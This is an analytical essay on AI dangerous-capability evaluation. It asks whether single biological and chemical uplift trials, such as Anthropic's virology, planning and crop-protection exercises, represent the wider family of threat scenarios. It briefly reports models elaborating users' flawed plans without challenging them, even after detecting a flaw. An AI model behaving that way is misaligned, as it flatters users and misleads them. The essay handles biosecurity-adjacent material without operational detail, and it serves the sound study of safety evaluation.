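When there is more than one path, a minimal set can mean different things. Suppose the main paths are A, which requires capabilities 1, 2, 3 and 4, and C, which requires 1, 2 and 5. If the threshold requires all five capabilities, a model that lacks 3 and 4 could complete C without reaching it. If it requires only the shared capabilities, 1 and 2, a model could reach it without being able to complete either path. The evaluator therefore needs a separate minimal set for each path and should treat the threshold as reached when a model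 has every capability in any one set. It is unclear from Google's wording which of these three definitions it means.

Google also sets alert thresholds, meant to show when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. These give some protection against rapid progress on the paths Google has identified, but less against unforeseen ones, because Google designs its early warning tests around scenarios from its own threat modelling.

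### The shared bottleneck

A bottleneck is a step that is hard enough to stop many attempts. If most scenarios in a family depend on the same bottleneck, an evaluator can test that step and learn something about all those scenarios. This takes less work than testing whole scenarios, but the evaluator has to know what each scenario requires, which steps are hard, and whether an actor could get around them.

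If the model can't help with the shared step, it can't get an actor past that step in any scenario that requires it. In the example, an actor who lacks capability 3 can't use a model that also lacks it to complete A, B, D or E. The result doesn't apply to C, which doesn't require capability 3, or to an actor who already has that capability and needs help with something else. If the model has capability 3, it removes one obstacle from four scenarios, but D still requires capability 6, which is much harder.

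Anthropic included the computational biology problem it ran with Dyno Therapeutics because it considers the design of biological sequences a common early input to many threat pathways, so progress in design would raise the risk in all of them. It calls the test a "necessary but insufficient" indicator of whether a model can design novel sequences. Design can be a common input without being necessary in every scenario, and known threats may require no new design. A poor result would therefore be more reassuring about novel threats than about known ones, which matches Anthropic's decision to list the test as evidence on novel weapons.

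The bottleneck can also change. If a model makes the hardest step easy, another step becomes the main obstacle, and testing the old one will reveal little about newer models. Evaluators then have to work out where attempts would now fail.

### A deliberately varied set

Seawright and Gerring's diverse method requires at least two cases that together cover the full range of the relevant characteristics. They think a sample chosen this way is probably more representative than any other small sample, including a typical case. An evaluator who finds similar uplift in very different scenarios has some reason to expect similar uplift in the scenarios that fall between them. If the results differ greatly, the evaluator knows that no single result can represent the family.

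The evaluator has to know which differences matter, and may get this wrong. An evaluator might choose scenarios D and E because together they exercise all six capabilities in the example, but they are also the two hardest scenarios. A model that supplied only capabilities 1 to 4 would fail at both and could still complete A and B. Adding B, the easiest scenario, would reveal this. An evaluator also should not treat the average of a varied set as the average of the family. If nine in ten scenarios in the family are easy and the evaluator tests one easy and one hard scenario, the hard one counts for half of the average instead of a tenth.

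In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) propose seven principles for biosecurity tests of AI agents. One is that tasks across benchmarks should sample a range of relevant capabilities. They find a benchmark particularly informative when its tasks match the steps of a path to harm, because an evaluator can then use the tasks together to estimate whether a model could complete the whole path. They would base threat models on both past attempts and what new technology makes possible.

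A small benchmark can't fully achieve both breadth across scenarios and depth along one path. The three tasks in ABC-Bench test different skills, but each corresponds to a step on the same potential path, so the benchmark samples one part of the family in some detail. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks don't cover every step and suggest that later work could add more.

The untested steps can greatly change a model's chance of completing the whole path. If a path has five independent steps and a model succeeds at each of the three tested steps 90% of the time, its chance of completing those three is 73%. If it also succeeds at each of the two untested steps 90% of the time, its chance of completing the path is 59%. If it succeeds at each of them only 20% of the time, the chance is about 3%. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps are unlikely to be independent and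 people can go back and correct a mistake.

Inexpensive tests of many scenarios can also help an evaluator choose which ones to test in detail. Seawright and Gerring recommend using data on many cases, when such data exist, to choose a few to study closely. An evaluator could similarly run automated tests on dozens of scenarios, identify those that look typical or extreme, and then run an uplift trial on one or two of them. The evaluator could at least show how the chosen scenarios compare with the others on the automated tests, although that comparison is useful only if results on those tests are related to uplift.

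### The UK's influenza scenario

Before COVID-19, the UK government relied mainly on a single influenza scenario to plan for pandemics. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, listed this reliance first among five major flaws in the country's approach to risk assessment.

Officials grouped related risks and described each group through a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which was supposed to be challenging but plausible. The scenario also had to be likely enough and sufficiently representative of the consequences. The risk assessments contained only two such scenarios for human infectious disease. In the 2019 edition's pandemic influenza scenario, half the population fell ill and 820,000 people died. The other scenario, a newly emerging infectious disease, involved 2,000 casualties and 200 deaths. The influenza scenario was about 4,100 times as deadly.

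The Department of Health and Social Care based the smaller scenario on the 2002–2003 SARS outbreak. Its expert advisers called such an event likely, but cautioned that they could not estimate its likelihood or impact any further. The Inquiry called it a significant error to use SARS as the only basis, because this implied to planners that a disease other than influenza would not spread enough to cause a pandemic.

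Planners chose influenza as a worst case and then also assumed it was representative enough of all pandemics. It may have been the worst case for deaths, but it wasn't the worst case for every capability the country might need. A smaller scenario assumed that basic contact tracing would control an outbreak, while the influenza scenario left out the effect of countermeasures. Contact tracing and pandemic scale each appeared in one of the scenarios, but neither scenario combined them, and planners didn't consider an emerging disease that would require tracing on that scale. A set of scenarios can likewise have a high coverage figure and still leave out a combination like this one.

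The Inquiry agreed that influenza was and remains the greatest pandemic risk, and it considered it rational to plan for both influenza and a smaller outbreak. But it objected that planners had excluded other possibilities, even though SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. It recommended that the UK's governments move away from single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range of scenarios that represents both the different risks and the variation within each. It also wanted them to give less weight to likelihood, so that they plan for unlikely events with very large effects.

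Katharine Hammond, who directed the secretariat responsible for the assessments from 2016 to 2020, gave the Inquiry the main argument for the old approach. She said it wasn't reasonable to plan for everything, and that the system used risk assessment to identify capabilities officials could quickly adapt to events. She was also concerned that several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources, and said her secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity". AI evaluators have much the same reason for testing only one or two scenarios in depth. However, even a brief comparison, short of a complete second plan, might have shown that a pandemic of another disease could require capabilities the UK's influenza plan lacked.

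The UK Government (2025) accepted that planning should not rest on a single reasonable worst case. It said its guidance already required departments to consider several scenarios, and promised to make the variations more prominent. But it defended the reasonable worst case as the right benchmark for generic capabilities that can be used in many kinds of emergency. This is a sensible use of one scenario if the capabilities really are generic. More hospital beds might help in most pandemics, for example, but a stockpile of influenza drugs would not.

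The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), an update published that July, announced a review of the risk assessment method. The review was due to begin in late 2025 and would examine how to give additional scenarios more prominence. The Cabinet Office had also started work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot to assess the country's ability to respond to a broader range of scenarios.

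A worst-case scenario can also distract people during an event. According to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, former cabinet secretary Lord Sedwill told the Inquiry that the government was slow to act early in the COVID-19 outbreak. He thought it had focused too much on how likely the reasonable worst case was and too little on what would probably happen.

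The precedent has limits as evidence. The Inquiry judged the scenarios knowing which disease had arrived, and it found four other major flaws, including a failure to plan for preventing the spread of disease. The precedent can't show how much better the UK would have done if only the scenario had been different. But the documents already showed the mistaken assumption that influenza could represent other pandemics, and officials could have questioned it without knowing which disease would arrive.

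### Natural events and adversaries

Planners can use past events as a rough guide to the likelihood of a natural disease outbreak, because nobody chooses a natural disease's characteristics in response to a government's plan. The UK estimated a 3% chance of an influenza pandemic in any year by counting three pandemics in the twentieth century. Past frequencies are a much weaker guide to which attack scenario will come next, because an attacker can study the defences and choose accordingly.

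In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a committee of the US National Research Council objected that the department's 2006 assessment treated an attacker's decisions like chance events. The department had divided attacks into a sequence of choices and events, then combined experts' estimates of the probability of each to find how likely each scenario was. The committee recommended modelling attackers as intelligent adversaries who observe defences and pursue their own aims. The probability of a scenario would then be a result of this modelling instead of being based on fixed estimates.

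A scenario that is typical of past attempts may stop being typical once people have a capable model, and strong safeguards on one route may lead an actor to another. Evaluators should therefore reconsider the representative scenario when a model's abilities or safeguards change, rather than reuse it for every model. They should ask what a determined actor would choose under the new conditions.

Planners for natural events can also correct a poor choice of scenario more easily. If an unexpected disease arrives, they can redirect staff, laboratories and money, as Hammond's defence assumes. A developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it can't recall published weights, so a poor choice is much harder to correct after an open release.

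As a practical compromise based on the design basis threat, an evaluator could fix the actor's skills, money and time, then let red-teamers look for the most promising route within those limits. The evaluator could then run the expensive trial on that route. The red-teamers would still miss some routes, but the choice would depend less on what the evaluator had imagined in advance.

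## What single-scenario trials did and found

### The virology protocol trial

In the virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic graded each written plan on a 96-point rubric with 18 critical-failure gates, each marking a mistake that would by itself make the whole procedure fail. Participants with access to the model averaged 4.3 critical failures. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if that average had been below 1.8, a tenth of the gates.

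| Group | Size | Mean critical failures (of 18) | Days in which to use 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 | 3 |
| Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 people | 5.6 | 4 |
| Internet only | 6 people | Charted, with no number in the text | Not stated |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 | Not applicable |

Nobody wrote a complete plan. The best plans written with Mythos Preview and with Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures, so even these would have failed if someone had followed them as written. The trial therefore shows how far people were from a workable plan, but it can't show how much the model raises the chance of success, because nobody succeeded.

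Anthropic reports that people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than the internet-only group. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial summary, puts the internet-only average at 11.6 critical failures, which would mean plans written with the model had about seven fewer. The 11.6 figure needs checking against Anthropic's chart, because the summary gives 6.5 for Opus 4.6 where Anthropic gives 6.6.

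The improvement over the older models is less certain. Anthropic says only that people with Mythos Preview did better "on average" than people with Opus 4.6. People with Opus 4.5 made fewer critical failures than people with its successor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic notes that trial conditions may explain some of the differences, since the Opus 4.5 groups could spread their 16 hours over an extra day. If an extra day or a different set of participants can change the average by one critical failure, a gap of 2.3 between groups of 12 and 10 is only suggestive.

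Mythos Preview working alone with extra software tools did about as well as it did with a biologist. The participants' doctorates may have added little to what the model could write by itself, so it would be easier to extend the result to people with less training. But five runs are too few to be confident of this, and a novice would have more trouble noticing errors in a plan.

Anthropic defines its thresholds against a baseline of 2023 tools, but the internet-only group presumably used the internet as it was at the time of the trial. The trial may therefore understate the uplift that matters for the threshold.

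The trial measures how well people write this plan with different kinds of help, so it directly tests one of the four links in the inference, the link from task to score. Anthropic has to assume the other three, including that the result also applies to people with less training and to plans for other agents.

Anthropic reported how many gates people failed but not which ones, which makes its claim that the task is representative harder to assess. Some mistakes could occur in almost any laboratory plan, while others are specific to one virus. If most of the 4.3 failures were general, they would probably recur in other scenarios, but if most were specific to this virus, the score would be of little use in predicting results for a different agent.

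Anthropic has also changed what the trial is supposed to represent. It called the trial an "ASL-4 virology uplift trial" in the Opus 4.5 system card and used nearly the same heading for Opus 4.6. ASL-4 is the level above the ASL-3 protections. By April 2026 Anthropic had stopped using these levels for its thresholds, and it listed the trial as evidence on known biological weapons, which fall under the lower of its two current thresholds. The task itself seems to have stayed much the same, since Anthropic compared scores across all three models.

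### The 2025 planning trial

An earlier Anthropic trial covered more of the route to a weapon. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric that covered the key steps. The institute listed no human uplift trial for the other six developers it examined (DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI).

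Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 with this trial, expert red teaming and several automated tests. The company could not rule out that the model gave enough help to require ASL-3 protections, so it released the model with them. Readers therefore can't attribute the decision to the planning trial alone.

Two working days is about 16 hours, roughly the time that participants in the later virology trial spent on a single procedure. If a route to harm has eight stages, a participant with 16 hours can spend only two hours on each. A broad plan covers more of the threat scenario, but a stage that looks right in outline can contain mistakes that appear only when someone writes it out in full, as the critical failures in the virology trial suggest. A high score on a broad plan is therefore weaker evidence that any one stage would work.

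### Scenarios that the participants chose

In a second trial with Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked ten biologists with doctorates to create their own catastrophic scenarios. Each could use the model and had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan, and several outside experts graded every plan. Anthropic listed this trial as evidence on novel weapons.

Anthropic would have considered the results notable if they stood out from those of earlier models and included at least one plan that graders judged both credible to execute and substantially improved by the model. No plan met this standard. Even the best had technical gaps, and the graders thought the results were consistent with those of previous models. The model sometimes elaborated a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it. However, experts who used the model during red teaming consistently built largely feasible scenarios.

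The result of the virology trial of Mythos Preview therefore depended on the average participant, while the result of the scenario trial depended on the best one. A best-case standard seems more suitable for a threat in which one success could be catastrophic, but it needs more participants. If one in ten such biologists could write a dangerous plan, a trial of ten would include none of them about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

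Letting participants choose the scenario is more realistic, since an attacker would also choose, and it can reveal routes that an evaluator hadn't considered, but it makes the results harder to interpret. As an invented example, suppose everyone who plans scenario A scores 60 and everyone who plans scenario C scores 40, whether or not they have the model. If eight of ten people with the model choose A, but only two of ten without it do, the group averages are 56 and 44. The model appears to add 12 points, although it improved nobody's plan for either scenario. It may still have helped by suggesting the easier scenario, but that is a different kind of uplift and might require different safeguards.

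Anthropic does not describe a control group that worked without the model in the scenario trial, so its graders had to judge how much the model had contributed to each plan. This is much harder than grading the plan itself, because a grader who recognises a good idea may not know whether the participant would have had it anyway.

Anthropic repeated the exercise in a different form for Claude Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026. It formed five teams of three, each with a biologist, someone with operational expertise and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with more help at the later stages than the earlier ones. Every plan had critical gaps when stress-tested. Because the April trial used individuals instead of teams, comparing the two trials can't separate the effect of the new model from that of having two colleagues.

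All five teams chose the same broad class of agent, so the trial sampled only one part of the scenario family when it could have sampled several. That class may have been the most promising, or the model may have steered the teams towards it. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, tended to arrive at the same design however people prompted it, which gives some support to the second explanation.

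If the model did steer the teams, it might steer an attacker in the same way. The class the teams chose would then be a sensible subject for a more detailed trial. The result would be less relevant to an attacker who used a different model or who needed help with an existing plan.

This design makes the task more representative of its scenario, because participants have to decide for themselves what the scenario requires. It does less to show whether the results apply to other scenarios. An evaluator could test this by assigning people to scenario A, B or C, with or without the model, and grading every plan on comparable rubrics. With ten people in each of the six groups, this would take 60 participants, more than twice as many as in Anthropic's April virology trial.

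### Novices in a laboratory

The participants in the trials above all worked on paper. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices did physical laboratory work, some with mid-2025 language models and others with only the internet. The tasks together modelled one multi-step workflow, which 5.2% of those with a model completed, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

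If the groups were nearly equal in size, those percentages correspond to four of 77 people in the model group and five of 76 in the internet group. One more success in the model group would have made the rates almost identical, so the internet group's small advantage means little. The trial provides no evidence that the models helped people complete the workflow, but it had too few successes to detect a modest effect.

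Hong and colleagues also estimated the effect on individual tasks, where there were more successes to compare. They found that people with a model succeeded about 1.4 times as often as the internet group on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Access to a model could therefore have reduced the success rate by about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times the internet group's rate. They chose this analysis after the trial, so the result is better treated as a reason for further work than as a firm finding.

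This trial tests some of the assumptions behind Anthropic's planning trials. Its participants are closer to the people with basic technical backgrounds in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, and they had to carry out the work as well as describe it. Because the tasks formed one connected workflow, Hong and colleagues could also measure both how people did on each task and how many completed the sequence.

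However, the workflow is only one part of one kind of route. Another scenario might require different laboratory skills, or depend mainly on obtaining materials or avoiding detection. Novices in a supervised trial also don't have to find a laboratory or hide what they are doing. The weak result therefore can't be applied to every scenario in which a novice uses a model, and neither could a strong one.

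The models are also out of date. They predate all three models in Anthropic's virology trial, and people have since had more time to learn to use such tools. Hong and colleagues' trial and Anthropic's differed in the models, the participants and the type of work, so there is no way to tell which difference explains why only one found a clear benefit. A trial of novices doing laboratory work with a 2026 model would help to separate these explanations.

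### Generalists and specialists

A shortage of world-leading specialists may be the main obstacle to making the novel weapons that CB-2 covers. Anthropic used a harmless task to test whether Mythos 5 could make up for that shortage. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists.

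Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that, without AI tools, the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days. Anthropic said the teams' results suggested that the model had cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge, and called the exercise its strongest single piece of evidence for CB-2 capability.

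Six teams are very few for such a conclusion. If all six had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places 20% of the time by chance (3/6 × 2/5). The result is consistent with the model having closed the gap, but it could also have occurred if specialists kept a moderate advantage and one or two of them performed worse than usual.

Anthropic repeated the task with Mythos 5.1, which it released in September 2026. This time, two specialist teams and three generalist teams took part, and the specialists scored slightly higher overall. The graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the strongest generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that generalists largely close the gap with specialists in this scenario, but that specialists are still better at noticing small technical problems. For example, specialists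 noticed that two parts of a strategy conflicted, which the model had not mentioned.

Both rounds suggest that any remaining gap between specialists and generalists on this task is small. They also show how easily the order of the two groups can change when a score depends on five or six teams. Anthropic's broader interpretation holds only if the gap was large without the model, and neither exercise tested teams without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that specialists would score 50 without the model and generalists 30, and that both score 70 with it. The model has then closed a gap of 20 points. If both groups would instead score 30 without it, the results with the model would look the same, but there would have been no gap to close.

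In the second round, seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model. This is evidence that the model helped a great deal, but it doesn't show that it helped generalists more than specialists. A few teams working without the model would have tested this directly, even if most of them had run out of time.

Protecting a crop is also very different from developing a weapon. Both involve combining published findings into a plan under unfamiliar constraints, but a weapon developer would need capabilities that the crop task didn't exercise, and the scarce specialists in weapons development may have knowledge that is harder to find in published work. Anthropic listed the exercise as evidence on both known and novel weapons. A harmless task lets evaluators test top specialists openly, but it is much less closely related to the threat scenario than the task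 in the virology trial was.

Anthropic's chemistry trial did include a group without the model: seven chemists with doctorates worked on designing a novel chemical agent with Mythos 5, and three worked with only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet-only group. But with three people in that group, one chemist scoring 30 points below their usual level would lower its average by 10 points and inflate the apparent uplift by the same amount.

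The chemistry results also show why one half of the CB-2 family may not represent the other. Expert red teamers usually rated the model's help with chemistry at or near specialist level, above the median rating for biology. An evaluator who tested only biology would have underestimated how much these experts thought the model could help a chemical attacker.

They also make it harder to say who gains most. Red teamers had thought that Mythos Preview helped most where the user knew least, but in the chemistry tests of Mythos 5, people with more expertise and prompting skill got more capability out of the model. Both could be true if novices improve more on what they could do before, while experts reach a higher level. In that case, an evaluator can't assume that a trial of people with doctorates gives either the highest or the lowest uplift in the family of scenarios.

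Anthropic's tests have moved away from the virology trial's design. That trial isn't among the tests in the Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1 system cards. The Mythos 5.1 card's human tests of biology are red teaming and the crop exercise, and neither compares people with a model to people without one. Anthropic says it may omit demanding work such as uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. Skipping these trials saves scarce expert time, but the earlier trials then have to represent new models as well as untested scenarios.

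### The latest judgments on novel weapons

Anthropic judged Mythos 5 under the revised wording of CB-2, which sets the threshold at whether a model can substitute for world-leading specialists. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the newsletter author thezvi objects that this is strictly harder to reach than the old wording about significant help, because the only obstacle that counts is a lack of world-class experts. A model might make a team much more dangerous by speeding up ordinary work or preventing common mistakes, without reaching the threshold.

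The wording also determines which trials are relevant. An uplift trial with an internet-only group measures fairly directly whether a model provides significant help. Testing whether a model can replace an expert requires a comparison group of specialists, as in the crop exercise. The virology trial had no such group, so even a much better score would not have shown whether the model could do this.

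Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The evidence that it had crossed included the crop exercise, the red teamers' opinions, and a test of predicting how altered viral components behave. The evidence against was that the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and that it tended to extend a user's plan even after detecting a flaw in it. Anthropic also thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially increase their chance of success. Under the threshold's earlier wording, that would have been a strong argument that the model had reached it.

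Anthropic gave two reasons for discounting strong test results. AI models often do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks, and getting the best from them still takes both scientific expertise and experience with language models. Both reasons suggest that a short trial overstates the danger. Anthropic also acknowledged that it couldn't check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work, so nobody knows how good the best plans were.

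Anthropic reached the same overall conclusion about Mythos 5.1. Biology experts gave it a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4, and red teamers who had tested both models rated it no higher than Mythos 5. Of three chemistry experts, two judged it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third rated it 0. No expert has given any Anthropic model the top rating. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had said it would treat top ratings from a third of the experts, with a minimum of three, as a meaningful sign of plausible CB-2 capability.

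Anthropic also asked its science fellows, who were not weapons experts, to try to design a novel or enhanced agent with Mythos 5.1. Their plans were only marginally feasible, with large gaps in the laboratory and operational parts. The fellows found they had to draw on their own scientific knowledge to ask useful questions. The results give some information about a less specialised group, but Anthropic described no comparison group, so they can't show how much the model changed what the fellows could do.

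Anthropic assessed two other models partly by comparing them with Mythos models. In July 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 5 had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities and posed no more chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5. In September, it reached the same judgment about Claude Opus 5.5, which differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

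Such comparisons are reasonable when two models have similar strengths, but a small average difference can hide a large difference in one scenario. In a hypothetical example, an older model gives an uplift of 10 points in each of scenarios A, B and C, while a newer one gives 5, 5 and 24. The average rises by about 1 point, but the uplift in C more than doubles.

Anthropic restricted access to advanced biological research capabilities in Claude Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5, although it had concluded that the model was below the CB-2 threshold. It applied the same expanded safeguards to Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A mistaken CB-2 judgment would therefore do less harm, because the protection no longer depends entirely on whether a handful of tests represent every way of developing a novel weapon.

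## What a pass or a fail on one scenario implies for the others

A model passes a dangerous capability test by succeeding at the task, or by helping a person succeed, so a pass is bad news and a fail is reassuring. What either result implies for an untested scenario depends on what that scenario requires. In the invented coverage example, scenario A needs capabilities 1 to 4. Suppose that success in any scenario takes every capability on its list, and that each capability has to reach the same level wherever it appears. A test of A then has these consequences:

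| Scenario | Capabilities needed | If the model passes A | If the model fails A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1, 2, 3 | It passes | Undetermined |
| C | 1, 2, 5 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| D | 3, 6 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| E | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Undetermined | It fails |

A model that passes A has every capability B needs, so it must pass B too. A model that fails A lacks at least one of capabilities 1 to 4, and since E needs all four, it must also fail E. Under this ordering argument, a pass carries over to scenarios that need nothing extra, and a fail carries over to scenarios that need everything the tested one does. The argument doesn't apply to C or D, because each needs something that A doesn't and leaves out something that A needs.

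A fail also doesn't show which capability is missing. There are 15 ways to lack at least one of four capabilities. The model could still pass B in only one of these cases (when it lacks capability 4 alone), C in three if it has capability 5, and D in seven if it has capability 6. Some gaps are more likely than others, so these counts aren't probabilities. Evaluators can narrow the possibilities by recording where an attempt failed. If capability 1 is missing, for example, the model also fails B and C but might still pass D.

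### When the assumptions don't hold

Scenarios often require the same capability at different levels. If A requires capability 3 at level 5 and B requires it at level 7, a model at level 6 can pass A and fail B. If A requires capability 4 at level 8 and E requires it only at level 5, a model at level 6 fails A but might pass E, even though E requires more capabilities. The ordering argument therefore works only if evaluators compare the required levels as well as the lists of capabilities.

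One capability can also substitute for another. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a proxy task gives good evidence of safety only if success at it is necessary for success at the dangerous task. If an actor can reach the same result by a route the evaluators didn't anticipate, failing the proxy task doesn't imply failing the dangerous one.

Substitution can make a pass misleading too. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) describes a method for inferring the capabilities of simulated agents from their results on tasks about object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists. The method worked well overall, but it couldn't detect agents that imitated this understanding by going to where they had last seen the reward. It also misjudged an agent that had the ability in only one type of task, because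 the statistical model didn't account for task type. The researchers could spot these errors because they had designed the agents and knew what each one could do, which evaluators of a new AI model don't know.

A model that fails A by itself because it lacks capability 4 could still help an actor who has that capability to complete A. What a fail on A implies for other scenarios therefore depends on why the model failed. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the research organisations SecureBio and RAND analysed transcripts from a 2025 laboratory study of novices, apparently the trial that Hong and colleagues published, and found that models often gave incorrect advice. This suggests that a lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only barrier.

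If novices failed because they lacked hands-on skill, the result may still hold for a better model, but it doesn't apply to people with laboratory experience. If they failed because of bad advice, the result may also apply to experienced people who can't spot the errors, but a better model could overturn it. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments may create a false sense of security if they rely on tacit knowledge (skill learned through practice that is hard to write down) as a barrier. If they are right, failures by novices are weak evidence about anyone more determined or better trained.

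A model may also fail because of how evaluators ran the test. According to Infobae, GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra. Yet when refusals earned no credit, Astra scored 63.3% on the test of hazardous knowledge, 15 points below GPT-Rosalind-6. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. Anyone who used Astra's score to measure its knowledge would have underestimated it considerably.

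A computing budget that is too small can have the same effect. *Review of the CB Risk Determination* (2026), an outside assessment of Anthropic's judgement on Claude Mythos 5.1, agrees that the model is probably below the threshold for novel weapons but questions the computational biology test, which gives each model a million tokens. The review prices those tokens at $50 and a comparable specialist's time at roughly $150 to $250 an hour, and estimates that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. It suggests that Anthropic show how the score changes with a larger budget. If the score keeps rising, a fail may only mean that the evaluators stopped the test too early.

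### A worked example of a fail

Without the strict assumptions, a fail changes the probability that a model is dangerous but doesn't settle whether it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous in some untested scenario, and that a model that isn't dangerous there fails the test 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would be dangerous in the untested scenario, and 665 of the other 700 would fail the test.

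If dangerous models fail the test 40% of the time, 120 of the 300 would fail, making up about 15% of all 785 fails. If they fail 80% of the time, 240 would fail, making up about 27% of all 905 fails. A fail therefore halves the estimated risk in the first case but lowers it only slightly in the second.

The two cases differ only in how representative the tested scenario is. A model that is dangerous in other scenarios usually passes the test in the first case and usually fails it in the second. At one extreme, if E were the only untested scenario and the strict assumptions held, a dangerous model could never fail A, so a fail would lower the estimated risk to zero. At the other, if dangerous models failed A as often as other models do (95% of the time), a fail would leave the estimate at 30%.

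The risk that remains after a fail is also concentrated in the scenarios the test represents worst. Suppose 150 of the 300 dangerous models are dangerous only in scenarios like E and never fail the test, while the other 150 are dangerous only in scenarios like D and fail it 80% of the time. The overall fail rate for dangerous models is again 40%, and the estimate falls to 15%. But all 120 dangerous models that fail are dangerous in scenarios like D, so repeating the test of A would do little to find them.

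A fail is even weaker evidence when the testing is poor. If the evaluators' prompts or budget were so inadequate in a third of tests that any model would fail, 180 dangerous models and about 677 others would fail in the first case, so a fail would lower the estimate to about 21% instead of 15%.

### Ruling out and ruling in

An evaluator can conclude that a model is dangerous from one serious scenario in which it clearly helps someone succeed, but concluding that it is not dangerous requires a claim about every scenario in the family. Whether the tested scenario represents the others therefore matters much more for a reassuring result than for an alarming one, provided that the alarming result comes from a realistic test and not a distant proxy.

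The best task for ruling out danger is one that is easy and necessary in every scenario, because a model that fails it can't do the harder things that depend on it. Passing such a task shows little, since many harmless models can pass it too. Ho and Berg (2025) similarly conclude in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that poor performance on biology benchmarks is a good sign, but strong performance is "highly ambiguous". The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a score below 60% is strong evidence against a capability and a higher score is only minor evidence for it.

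A test meant to show that a model is dangerous should be hard and cover the whole task, because sceptics can dismiss a positive result if the test left out the difficult part. Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, proposes a randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and half only the internet, and each would have $50,000, a secure laboratory and about three months. Righetti thinks that success in such a trial could convince decision-makers to accept very costly safeguards. But if both groups often succeeded, the trial would show that non-experts can do the work, without showing that the model made the difference.

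Even this trial would test only one scenario. Righetti asks how evaluators would choose the virus, given that some are harder to make than others, and whether a 5% success rate among participants would justify drastic action. A clear success would still show that the model can help non-experts with work of this difficulty, but a failure by every participant would not rule out success by an easier route.

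The table shows the difference with invented numbers, again starting from a 30% chance of danger. The last row is for the easy task after models have improved so much that nearly all pass it.

| Test | Dangerous models that fail | Other models that fail | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and necessary | 2% | 30% | 3% | 38% |
| Hard and complete | 70% | 99.5% | 23% | 96% |
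| Easy and necessary, later | 0.1% | 2% | 2% | 30% |

A fail on the easy task lowers the estimate to 3%, while a fail on the hard task lowers it only to 23%. A pass on the hard task raises the estimate more than a pass on the easy one. An evaluator who has only a hard test can therefore justify alarm if the model passes, but can't offer much reassurance if it fails.

### When models pass the rule-out test

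In the last row, a fail would still be very reassuring, but only 2% of the harmless models would fail. Nearly every model passes, and a pass leaves the estimate at 30%, so the test has become saturated as a way of ruling out danger.

Anthropic had used a set of tests for automated AI research to show that models lacked skills they would need to speed up AI research substantially. Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the top human thresholds on all the tests, so Anthropic said the set "no longer provides evidence" that capabilities are below the level of concern. It still reported the scores, but only to compare models.

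Biology tests have also offered less reassurance as models have improved. Anthropic treats scores above 0.80 on two long virology tasks for AI agents as notable. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 on the first and 0.91 on the second, while Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94. The first task could therefore offer some reassurance about Opus 4.6 but not about the newer Mythos Preview, although their scores differed by only 0.02. Anthropic also dropped the biology tests that Claude Opus 4.5 had saturated.

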